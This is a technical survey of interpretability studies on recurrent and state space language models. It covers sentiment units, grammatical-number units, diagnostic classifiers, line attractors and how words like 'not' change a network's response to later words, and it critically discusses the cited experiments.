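Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. They then trained a linear classifier to predict sentiment from the network's final cell state, and found that it relied mostly on one unit. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of a standard set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at 1 or −1, the network generated positive or negative reviews respectively, though the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences.

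Radford and colleagues concluded that this one number held almost all the sentiment information in the network. That doesn't follow, because the other units may contain the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) checked this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by deleting the unit and training a new classifier on the remaining units. The table gives the percentage of reviews classified correctly.

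| Reviews | All units | Sentiment unit deleted | Sentiment unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Short film reviews | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Product reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| Full film reviews | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment unit made almost no difference. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the treebank, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most beat the sentiment unit. They treat this as evidence against the unit's importance, but a single unit that does nearly as well as 100 others combined is still exceptional. The test does show that the rest of the network also contains information about sentiment. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) likewise found that randomly chosen units could do well on some language tasks, especially complex ones such as predicting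 syntax, because the information was spread out and repeated across units.

A retrained classifier shows what information is available in the state, not what the original network uses when it writes. Fixing the unit's value comes closer to testing use, and the result suggests that the unit influences the text. Neither experiment shows whether the network could still write a consistently negative review without the unit.

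The final cell state is also a poor summary of a short review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the single word "Wonderful" to the end of every treebank sentence, accuracy using all units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. With cell states averaged over the whole sentence, accuracy was 89.13 per cent. Full film reviews needed about ten added words for a similar effect.

### Two units for grammatical number

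The strongest evidence for local codes in LSTMs comes from *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019). They studied an LSTM with 1,300 units trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia. Without retraining the network, they set one unit at a time to zero and checked whether the network still preferred the correct verb form. Only two units had a large and consistent effect on the hardest sentences, where a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb. One unit mattered for singular subjects and the other for plural ones.

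| Sentence | Intact network | Relevant unit removed |
|---|---|---|
| "the boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| "the boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | 48.0% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The singular unit's input gate opens at a singular subject and then closes, so "cars" can't overwrite the stored value. Its forget gate stays close to 1 until the verb, and its output gate opens just before the verb is due. This kind of storage is one reason an LSTM has a separate cell.

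The same network also used a distributed code. In "the boy greets", removing any single unit had little effect. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on all the cells except the two number units, and it could still identify the subject as singular or plural for several words. Once the network read a second noun, the remaining cells encoded that noun's number instead. The LSTM therefore spread number across many units over short distances and relied on two dedicated units over longer ones.

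### Training a classifier on the whole state

Information spread across many units calls for a method that examines all the units together. *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) develops one on a task with known intermediate steps. The researchers trained gated recurrent networks with 15 hidden units to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading one number, operator or bracket at a time.

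They considered two ways a network could solve these sums. It could compute each bracket separately and keep the unfinished results on a stack, or it could keep a running total and remember whether to add or subtract the next number. After reading the 3 in the example, a network using a stack would be working with 2 − 3 = −1, the value inside the current bracket, while one using a running total would have 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

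Hupkes and colleagues first plotted all 15 units. Two of them changed sharply whenever the running-total method would switch between adding and subtracting, but one of these had almost no weight in the readout. Another unit might have been tracking how far a minus sign applied. The plots gave useful hints but didn't show which strategy the network was using. Such plots also miss anything that several units represent jointly, and even for this small network, the researchers couldn't work out the rest of what it was doing by looking at them.

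They therefore trained what they call diagnostic classifiers. The method keeps the trained network fixed, runs it on many sums and records its hidden state $h_t$ after every symbol. For each strategy, one calculates the value $z_t$ that the network ought to be storing at that point, then fits a linear prediction

$$\hat z_t = w\cdot h_t + b$$

and tests it on new sums. If the predictions are accurate, the state contains that value in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The choice of axes doesn't matter, because rotating $h_t$ and $w$ together leaves every prediction unchanged.

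Over 5,000 sums with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and 0.52 with the values for the stack. A classifier also predicted with 93 per cent accuracy whether the network should be adding or subtracting on sums of this length. The running total is the better description, but it isn't exact. The predicted total changed gradually where the true total jumps, and it was poor for sums whose brackets all close at the end. Such sums should be easy for the running-total strategy, since the network never has to return to an earlier operator after a bracket closes.

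The main objection to diagnostic classifiers is that a network need not use the information they find. In the two-unit example, $b = (h_1 - h_2)/2$, so a linear classifier would recover formality perfectly from a network whose score doesn't depend on it. Lakretz and colleagues call this kind of evidence indirect for the same reason. Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear classifier so that it would read out a value instead of computing one, and warn that a more complex classifier might find features the network doesn't use. But a network could store the stack in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, so the correlation of 0.52 doesn't completely rule out a stored stack.

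Changing the state and observing the output gives better evidence of what the model uses, but the type of change matters, and removing units can make them seem less important than they are. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) ranked units by how much they revealed about grammatical gender in Spanish. Removing the top 50 units in one layer caused errors in only 1 per cent of words. Shifting the same units towards their values for the other gender caused errors in 49 per cent, and most of these were the right word in the wrong gender.

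### A verdict stored along a line

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the whole-state approach to sentiment in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained LSTMs, simple recurrent networks and two other gated designs on three collections of reviews, including the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Plots of single units over time looked impossible to interpret. But when they ran 1,000 reviews through a trained LSTM, two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in its state. Before training, the variation was spread over many more directions.

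They then searched for fixed points, which are states that the network leaves unchanged when it receives no input. Writing $F$ for one update of the network and $N$ for the number of units, they started from many states that occurred in real reviews and adjusted each one to minimise

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

until almost no movement remained. This gave about 500 approximate fixed points for each type of network, and they lay close to a single curve that ran in roughly the same direction as the readout weights. Researchers call this a line attractor, because the state moves towards the line from either side but hardly moves along it unless a word pushes it.

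Words such as "amazing" push the state towards one end of the line and words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, while neutral words have little effect. The position on the line therefore tracks the sentiment of the review so far. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, a push along the line would take around 1,000 words to fade to 37 per cent of its size. The average review has about 175 words, after which about 84 per cent of the push would remain. Changes in most other directions fade much sooner.

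If the line is roughly straight, the state is

$$h_t \approx \bar h + \theta_t\, m$$

where $\bar h$ is a point on the line, $m$ is its direction and $\theta_t$ is the current position. The class score then depends on the verdict through $\theta_t\,(v_c\cdot m)$, a sum over all units. Suppose that 60 units contribute equally to this sum. Each one holds a sixtieth of the verdict's effect on the score, mixed with whatever else the unit represents, so no single bar in a heatmap would stand out. A sentiment neuron would be the special case in which the line runs along one unit's axis.

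A line attractor explains how these networks add up evidence, but not how they handle word order. Moving along the line amounts to counting positive and negative words, and a classifier that ignores word order did almost as well as the LSTMs. It reached 79.7 per cent on the treebank, compared with 80.1 for the LSTM, and 93.4 per cent on Yelp reviews, compared with 95.1. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that a further mechanism dealt with phrases such as "not bad", and later work examined how modifiers briefly push the state off the line. The pattern also had exceptions, such as the simple recurrent network trained on Yelp reviews, which had an unstable oscillation.

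Directions have since proved useful in much larger models. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that a single direction captured most of the sentiment in a range of language models, and showed by intervention that the models use it. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) deleted one such direction in three recent models, which made a classifier trained on the unaltered states less accurate. That classifier wasn't retrained, so unlike Donnelly and Roegiest's classifiers, it couldn't switch to other copies of the information.

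Single units are also still useful if researchers study them in groups. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradient-based attribution to find the units responsible for particular behaviours in language models. They examined units in the Transformer's feed-forward layers, where the activation function acts on each unit separately, so the units are not an arbitrary set of axes. About 100 of these units were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

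## Using derivatives to follow the network's state through a sentence

Researchers can differentiate the state as well as the class score at every word to separate three effects that end-of-sentence saliency combines in its score for "not": how "not" changed the state, what later words did to that change, and how strongly the readout responds to the result. Because end-of-sentence saliency combines these effects, it doesn't explain how "not" changes the effect of "good", and a line attractor doesn't explain this either.

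### Derivatives of the state

Write one update of the network as $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the new word and $h_t$ is the full state, including the cell state in an LSTM. The update has two Jacobians:

$$J^{\text{inp}}_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t}, \qquad J^{\text{rec}}_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_{t-1}}$$

The input Jacobian $J^{\text{inp}}$ describes how the state responds to the next word, and the recurrent Jacobian $J^{\text{rec}}$ describes how a small change in the state affects the next state. Multiplying the input Jacobian at word $t$ by the recurrent Jacobians of the later steps gives the matrix $\partial h_T/\partial x_t$, the derivative of a later state with respect to an earlier word. Saliency multiplies this matrix by the readout weights, which leaves one number per component of $x_t$.

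An invented network with two numbers in its state shows what that loses. The verdict $\theta$ is the running sentiment and also the class score. The modifier level $m$ changes the effect of the next word:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + (1 + m_{t-1})\,s_t, \qquad m_t = 0.7\,m_{t-1} + q_t$$

Here $s_t$ is 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for other words, and $q_t$ is −2 for "not" and 0 for other words.

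| Words so far | Verdict | Modifier level | Effect of "good" if it comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "not" | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| "not the" | 0 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| "not the the" | 0 | −0.98 | 0.02 |

The verdict and its derivative with respect to "not" are 0 in every row, so saliency at this point would give "not" no importance. But the state has changed, and this affects the input Jacobian, $1 + m$, shown in the last column. With a neutral word, the recurrent Jacobian keeps the verdict unchanged and multiplies the modifier level by 0.7, which is why the negation has worn off after two neutral words.

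For the complete phrase "not good", the verdict's derivatives are 1 for "not" and −1 for "good". The multiplying and adding networks both gave these values earlier, so first derivatives at a single point weren't enough to distinguish them. Comparing the input Jacobian with and without "not" is enough, because in a network that only adds, "good" would have the same effect in every row.

### How long a word's influence lasts

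Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, measured memory using the derivatives of a later state. They trained an LSTM with 256 cells to predict the next word of newspaper text. For each delay, they computed the matrix of derivatives of the cell state with respect to the embedding of the word that many steps earlier, and averaged these matrices over many positions. Singular value decomposition then gave the directions in the embedding that the average matrix stretches most, and the factor, or singular value, by which it stretches each one. Rotating the units doesn't change the singular values, so unlike a heatmap, they don't depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

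The singular values fell sharply over about five words, though some influence remained after more than 20. The memory also became more selective as the delay grew, with the strongest direction making up a larger share of the total and reaching 16 per cent after 29 words.

Part of the fall may come from the averaging. If "good" pushes the state one way in most sentences and the opposite way after "not", the two tables of derivatives partly cancel, and the smaller average looks like forgetting. Averaging the sizes of the derivatives would avoid this cancellation.

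The scale of the embeddings matters too. With embeddings trained together with the network, nouns affected the cell state more than adverbs did (largest singular values of 1.66 and 1.44). With ready-made embeddings, the order reversed (0.42 for nouns and 0.59 for adverbs). A follow-up, *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models* (Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq), points out that an important property can have a small derivative if the embeddings represent it by a large step. It therefore rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. The sharp early fall remained after this correction.

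The follow-up also tests the method on artificial sequences where the researchers knew what the network had to remember. In these sequences, a single token such as A is followed by 15 copies of an earlier token, a new single token, and then 15 copies of A. An LSTM with 50 units learned this pattern almost perfectly. A linear classifier could identify A from the cell state until the copies of A ended, about 31 steps after A first appeared.

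The derivatives, by contrast, shrank after A appeared, grew again as the copies of A approached, and dropped after 16 and 32 steps. Verwimp and colleagues conclude that large singular values mean an input is still important. The two drops fit this conclusion, but the classifier could still identify A while the derivatives were shrinking. The size of a derivative is therefore a better guide to how strongly the state currently responds to a word than to whether the network has stored it.

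Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, measured memory without derivatives. They gave 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* to the LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues had found the two number units. They split each sentence at ", and", replaced the first part with random passages from the novel, and counted how many words of the unchanged second part passed before each unit's activity became similar again. Replacing a whole passage is a large change, so saturation can't hide its effect as it can with a derivative.

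About 70 per cent of the 635 units they could measure had a timescale below three words, and about 13 per cent had one above seven. This agrees with Verwimp and colleagues' picture of a mostly short memory with a small lasting part. The number units had timescales of only about three words, although they can store a subject's number past other nouns. This is probably because a clause after ", and" often has its own subject, which overwrites the stored number. After a full stop, most units kept little of the earlier text. How long a unit keeps information depends partly on the words that follow, so one average timescale can be misleading.

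Computing the gradient again at every output can show how the network's use of earlier text changes as it processes a passage. Madsen (2019), in *Visualizing memorization in RNNs*, did this for networks that predict the current word from the letters typed so far, mapping the size of the gradient of the correct word's score with respect to each earlier letter. At the start of a word, the networks were sensitive to earlier words, but they became more sensitive to the word's own letters as more were typed. When "grammar" appeared for the second time in a passage, a gated recurrent unit network (GRU) predicted it from one letter, while the LSTM needed at least four.

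With only the first letter of "schools" typed, the LSTM's map covered almost the whole sentence, but the LSTM's suggestions were far from correct. Madsen takes this as a sign that the LSTM could remember distant text but not use it. The map can't fully support that, because it explains the score of "schools", a word the LSTM didn't suggest. The gradients for the words it did suggest might have looked different. A separate count of correct guesses by the number of letters typed provides better evidence. The GRU did better with few letters and the LSTM with many, though their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 52.0 and 51.4 per cent. Madsen warns that the differences may depend on the data and training settings.

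### How "not" changes the response to the next word

These studies measure how long a word's influence lasts, but not what the influence does. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) examines how modifiers work in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. The network used word order, since shuffling the words of the test reviews lowered its accuracy by about 4 per cent, to near that of a classifier that only counts words.

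The earlier analysis by Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated the network near a fixed point $h^*$ by a linear update:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J^{\text{rec}}(h_{t-1}-h^*) + J^{\text{inp}}x_t$$

Both Jacobians are fixed here, so a word's effect $k$ steps later is $(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}} x_t$ whatever the other words are, and the effects of different words add up. This approximation can't represent negation, however accurate the Jacobians are.

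Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore recomputed the input Jacobian at $h^{\text{mod}}$, the state just after a modifier:

$$h_t - F(h^{\text{mod}},0) \approx J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\text{mod}},0)}\,x_t$$

The term $F(h^{\text{mod}},0)$ is the state the network would move to with no input, so the right-hand side estimates what the next word adds. Since $x_t$ is a one-hot vector, multiplying the Jacobian by it selects that word's column. The estimate could have been poor, because going from no word to a whole word is a large step.

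They first tested it on an artificial language. Its ordinary words are worth −2 points (like "awful"), −1 ("bad"), 0 ("the"), 1 ("good") or 2 ("awesome"). An intensifier doubles the value of the next word, and a negator flips the sign of the next four words' values. A GRU learned to output the running total of random 50-word texts, so it counted "good" as 1, "extremely good" as 2 and "not the the good" as −1.

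Ordinary sentiment words moved the state along the line that stored the total. The modifiers pushed it off the line, to places where the input Jacobian was different. The state stayed off the line for exactly as long as each modifier applied, which was one word after "extremely" and four after "not". On average, the linear estimate of the next word's effect was 92 per cent as large as the real effect. When the researchers removed one direction from the state after "extremely" and two from the state after "not", the modifiers no longer affected "bad".

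This is a clean demonstration, but the task made it easier. During training, the network received the correct total after every word, whereas a real review has one label for the whole text. Training on reviews provides no labels for which words are modifiers or how long they apply.

### Searching for modifiers in real reviews

For the Yelp network, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched for modifiers by looking for words that change the input Jacobian. They started from one point $h^*$ on the line, gave the network each of the 10,000 most common words in turn, and computed

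$$\Delta J^{\text{inp}} = J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\text{mod}},0)} - J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^*,0)}, \qquad h^{\text{mod}} = F(h^*, x^{\text{mod}})$$

They measured the size of this change by squaring all its entries, adding them up and taking the square root. Most words changed the Jacobian very little, but a few changed it a lot. The words above their threshold of 0.1 included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely".

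The list also included "zero", "two", "poisoning" and "worst". "Zero" makes sense in reviews, where "zero stars" and "five stars" mean opposite things. "Poisoning" and "worst" are harder to explain. A strongly negative word might saturate some units and so weaken the response to the words that follow, which would change the Jacobian even though the word doesn't modify a phrase linguistically. The threshold was arbitrary, though the researchers say their results don't depend much on it.

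The size of the change doesn't show its direction, so they also plotted a "barcode" for each modifier. For a test word $x$ and readout weights $v$, it is

$$\text{barcode}(x) = v^\top \Delta J^{\text{inp}}\,x$$

The barcode estimates how much the modifier changes the test word's effect on the class score. Across 100 positive and 100 negative test words, the values for "the" were close to zero. "Extremely" made positive words more positive and negative words more negative, while "not" did the opposite.

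A barcode value is the change in a word's effect, so it has to be compared with the word's usual effect. If "good" normally adds 1 to the score, a value of −0.5 means that its effect is halved, and a value of −2 means that its effect is reversed. Barcodes could also distinguish the two rules that Zhu and colleagues tested on human ratings. If "not" reversed every word, each value would be minus twice the word's usual effect. If "not" shifted every word by a constant, all positive words would have the same value. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo say that negation in their network is closer to a shift, which matches what Zhu and colleagues found.

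In this network, "not" made the effect of negative words more positive, which it almost never did in Li and colleagues' bidirectional LSTM. The Yelp network learned from hundreds of thousands of reviews instead of a few thousand sentences, so it may have seen enough examples of phrases like "not bad".

### Two directions for all modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then collected the states that followed all the modifiers and found the directions in which they varied most, excluding the direction of the line. Two directions explained 96.2 per cent of the variance. Intensifiers lay in one part of this plane and negators in another. So the network doesn't need a separate mechanism for each modifier, although directions that explain most of the variance don't necessarily account for most of the effect on the score.

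The usual plot of the network's state, along the two directions in which it varies most, would have missed this plane. Most of the variation comes from the running verdict, and the modifiers' deflections hardly appear in those two directions. The deflections are small and brief, but they change the effect of the next word.

The deflections faded with average decay times of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. A decay time is how long a deflection takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its original size. At these rates, only 2 per cent of the average deflection would remain after ten words in the faster direction, and 10 per cent in the slower one. The researchers' conclusion that modifiers stay active for tens of words therefore seems too generous. "A few words" describes the main effect better and matches their plots, where the state returned to the line within five to ten steps.

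The two directions changed the effects of sentiment words in similar but not identical ways. The effect of "stars" depended strongly on the faster direction and hardly at all on the slower one. "Zero" and "five" pushed the state only in the faster direction. This suits phrases such as "zero stars", where the number matters for the next word.

They summarised the mechanism with a bilinear model, in which the input Jacobian changes in proportion to how far the state has moved in a few directions:

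$$J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\text{mod}},0)} \approx J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^*,0)} + \sum_{p=1}^{P}\big((h^{\text{mod}}-h^*)\cdot m^p\big)\,A^p$$

Each $m^p$ is a direction in the state, and each $A^p$ is a fixed table of how moving in that direction changes the response to every word. The two-number network at the start has exactly this form with one term, since its input Jacobian is $1+m$. For the Yelp network, one term captured 83 per cent of the Jacobian's variation across modifiers, two terms captured 96 per cent and three captured 98 per cent.

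All these comparisons start from the same point on the line, so they don't show whether "not" works differently in a review that is already very negative. It may, because Ming and colleagues found that the effect of "though" on the state depended on the preceding words. Repeating the search from several points on the line would be a simple way to check.

### Removing the modifier directions

To test whether the network depends on these directions, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed them from the state after every word. The network could still add up sentiment, but "not" and "extremely" no longer changed its response to "This movie is awesome" as they had before. Over the whole test set, accuracy fell by about as much as it did when they shuffled the words. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

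Unlike Li and colleagues' heatmaps of "not good", this test shows what the network uses. The random directions are a weak comparison, though, because the state varies mainly in a few directions and usually varies little along a random one. It is more persuasive that the network could still add up sentiment, since general damage to the state would probably have affected that too.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found similar modifier directions in an LSTM, but no clear ones in a simple recurrent network, which hardly responded to modifiers. They suspect this is because simple networks are hard to train, not because they are incapable of the mechanism. Their simple network learned from long reviews, so the result may not apply to Li and colleagues' simple network, which learned from single sentences and phrases.

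### Extra weight for the first and last words

The Yelp network also gave extra weight to the beginning and end of a review, by two different mechanisms. Training had set the initial state far from the line, and the barcode for this state looked like that of an intensifier. The first few words therefore counted for more, as if "extremely" came before them.

The last words of a review get extra weight because a sentiment word first moves the class score by more than its lasting effect. The excess fades over about 50 words, so the last words still have it when the network makes its decision. The researchers traced the excess to two patterns in the recurrent Jacobian, with decay times of about 7 and 20 words.

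Both effects seem to be real but small, judging by Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's tests. Removing the modifier directions from the initial state reduced test accuracy by 0.17 per cent, or 68 reviews. Adding 50 blank words to the end of each review, so that the excess could fade, reduced it by 0.05 per cent, or 20 reviews. A difference of 20 among roughly 40,000 reviews might be chance, but in the much larger training set the same change reduced the number of correctly classified reviews by about 1,000.

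The effect at the end is one reason the brightness of late words in saliency maps can be partly accurate. In this network, the last words influence the decision more than the same words do in the middle. A single derivative taken at the end of the text can't show whether a late word is bright because of this extra influence, a preceding modifier, or the fading of earlier words.

### Adding modifiers to a word count

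If the mechanism is as simple as the bilinear model suggests, a much simpler classifier should be able to copy it. An ordinary word count gives each word a fixed weight $\beta$ and adds the weights up. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo let each modifier start a signal that fades exponentially over the following words. With one extra list of weights, $\beta_{\text{mod}}$, the score is

$$\sum_t \big(\beta(x_t) + r_t\,\beta_{\text{mod}}(x_t)\big) + b$$

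where $r_t$ is the strength of the signal that remains from earlier modifiers. They used 400 modifiers and three extra lists, and treated the beginning and end of the text as two more modifiers with lists of their own. The table gives the percentage of reviews that each model classified correctly, on Yelp reviews and on film reviews from IMDB.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 93.57 | 89.47 |
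| Word count with start and end effects | 94.37 | 89.60 |
| Word count with modifiers | 95.40 | 90.68 |
| Word count with both | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |
| Simple recurrent network | 92.96 | 89.55 |

On Yelp, the full model closes about 90 per cent of the gap between the word count and the GRU. Once the model includes modifiers, the start and end effects add only 0.23 points, close to what the GRU lost in the two tests above.

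The pattern is weaker on IMDB, where the GRU was barely better than the word count, so there was little improvement to explain. The LSTM was the best model, and the full word count closed about 60 per cent of the gap to it. Either the LSTM used something besides modifiers and position, or the smaller data set made the extra weights harder to learn.

Similar accuracy also doesn't prove that two models work the same way. The full model has about six weights per vocabulary word instead of one, and some of its improvement may come from that flexibility. Checking whether it misclassifies the same reviews as the GRU would be a stronger test.

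Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied only sentiment, where the network has to store little more than one running total. Their networks also read in one direction, so a word can modify only what comes after it. They expect the reverse half of a bidirectional network to have modifiers that act on earlier text, such as the ending "-less" in "soulless".

### Errors that build up over many steps

These linear approximations are all local, but the network's state keeps moving. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, describe two resulting problems. It's often unclear which fixed point to use for a given state, and the approximation's errors build up over many steps until it no longer follows the network. Earlier studies, including the one that found the line attractor for sentiment, therefore restarted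 the approximation from the network's true state at every step.

Restarting the approximation makes it look accurate, but conclusions about long memory depend on its behaviour over many steps. A deflection that keeps 99.9 per cent of its size at each word has a decay time of about 1,000 words, while one that keeps 99 per cent has a decay time of about 100. An error of less than 1 per cent per step can therefore change the estimated decay time tenfold.

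Smith and colleagues train a second system alongside the network to avoid these problems. Its state $a_t$ follows a linear update around a point $e_t$, which a small additional network $E$ chooses from the previous state:

$$a_t = e_t + J^{\text{rec}}(e_t)\,(a_{t-1}-e_t) + J^{\text{inp}}(e_t)\,x_t, \qquad e_t = E(a_{t-1})$$

Both Jacobians come from the original network. Training adds a penalty when $e_t$ is far from a fixed point or when $a_t$ differs from the network's own state. The linear system could then run through whole sequences without restarting, with much smaller errors than the usual method.

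The drawback, as with saliency-guided training, is that training the two together can change the network. On a task that required remembering three binary values, the jointly trained network learned a different set of fixed points from a normally trained network, even when the researchers started with one.

Smith and colleagues tested their model on two artificial tasks and on brain recordings from a monkey, not on language. The model might have difficulty with "not", because its linear updates are centred on fixed points, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had to examine states away from fixed points to see what modifiers do.

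### Measures from control theory

Control theory, the engineering study of how to steer systems, has long used the same Jacobians. In control theory, a state is controllable if inputs can move it to any desired value, and observable if it can be worked out from the outputs. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applied both ideas to single units in small feed-forward networks, using the unit's sensitivity to the input and the output's sensitivity to the unit. The chain rule multiplies these two sensitivities in a saliency score.

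Moon ranks the combined patterns by their Hankel singular values, a measure from control theory. Here these equal the singular values of the ordinary derivative table from input to output. For a network with one output, the only nonzero value is the length of the plain gradient. The measure therefore has the gradient's problem with saturation, and in Moon's own examples it shrinks when units saturate. It does add a way to see which units carry the signal.

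For state space models, Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMamba*, first scored each input by its effect on the final state. The scores were high only near the end of the sequence, for the same reason that derivatives fade in these models. They called this "vanishing influence" and considered it misleading, since their image classifier doesn't use the final state. It averages the outputs of all the steps. They therefore added up an input's effects on its own output and on every later one:

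$$\text{Influence}(k) = \lVert C_k B_k\rVert + \sum_{j=k+1}^{L}\Big\lVert C_j\,\Big(\prod_{i=k+1}^{j-1} A_i\Big) B_k\Big\rVert$$

Here $L$ is the length of the sequence. It makes sense to match the derivative to what the classifier receives, so if an LSTM's readout uses only the last state, a score based on that state is the right one, even if the score fades. The printed algorithm doesn't quite compute this formula, because it adds up the later effects before measuring their size, so effects in opposite directions can cancel.

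In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) applied the score to three Mamba language models, one with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion. In all three, recent words had much more influence than early ones, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' noise tests. The influence was concentrated in the middle and later layers. Only one of the two larger models gave content words more influence than function words, so that difference depends on training as well as size.

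Mabrok and Zafari also treat the score as an indicator of a model's capacity because it grew with model size. This is doubtful, since the score depends on the scale of the numbers inside a model. Doubling a layer's inputs and halving the weights applied to them would halve the layer's score without changing its outputs.

The score is a gradient with some terms left out, although they present it as an alternative to gradient methods. Like MambaLRP, it treats $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants. Within a layer, a stored "not" can change the response to the next word only because $A_t$ and $C_t$ depend on that word, so the score omits the effect that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured. In deeper layers, the input may already combine "not" with the next word, so some of the effect could appear there. Computing the full input Jacobian of a Mamba layer before and after "not" would show how much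 the score misses.
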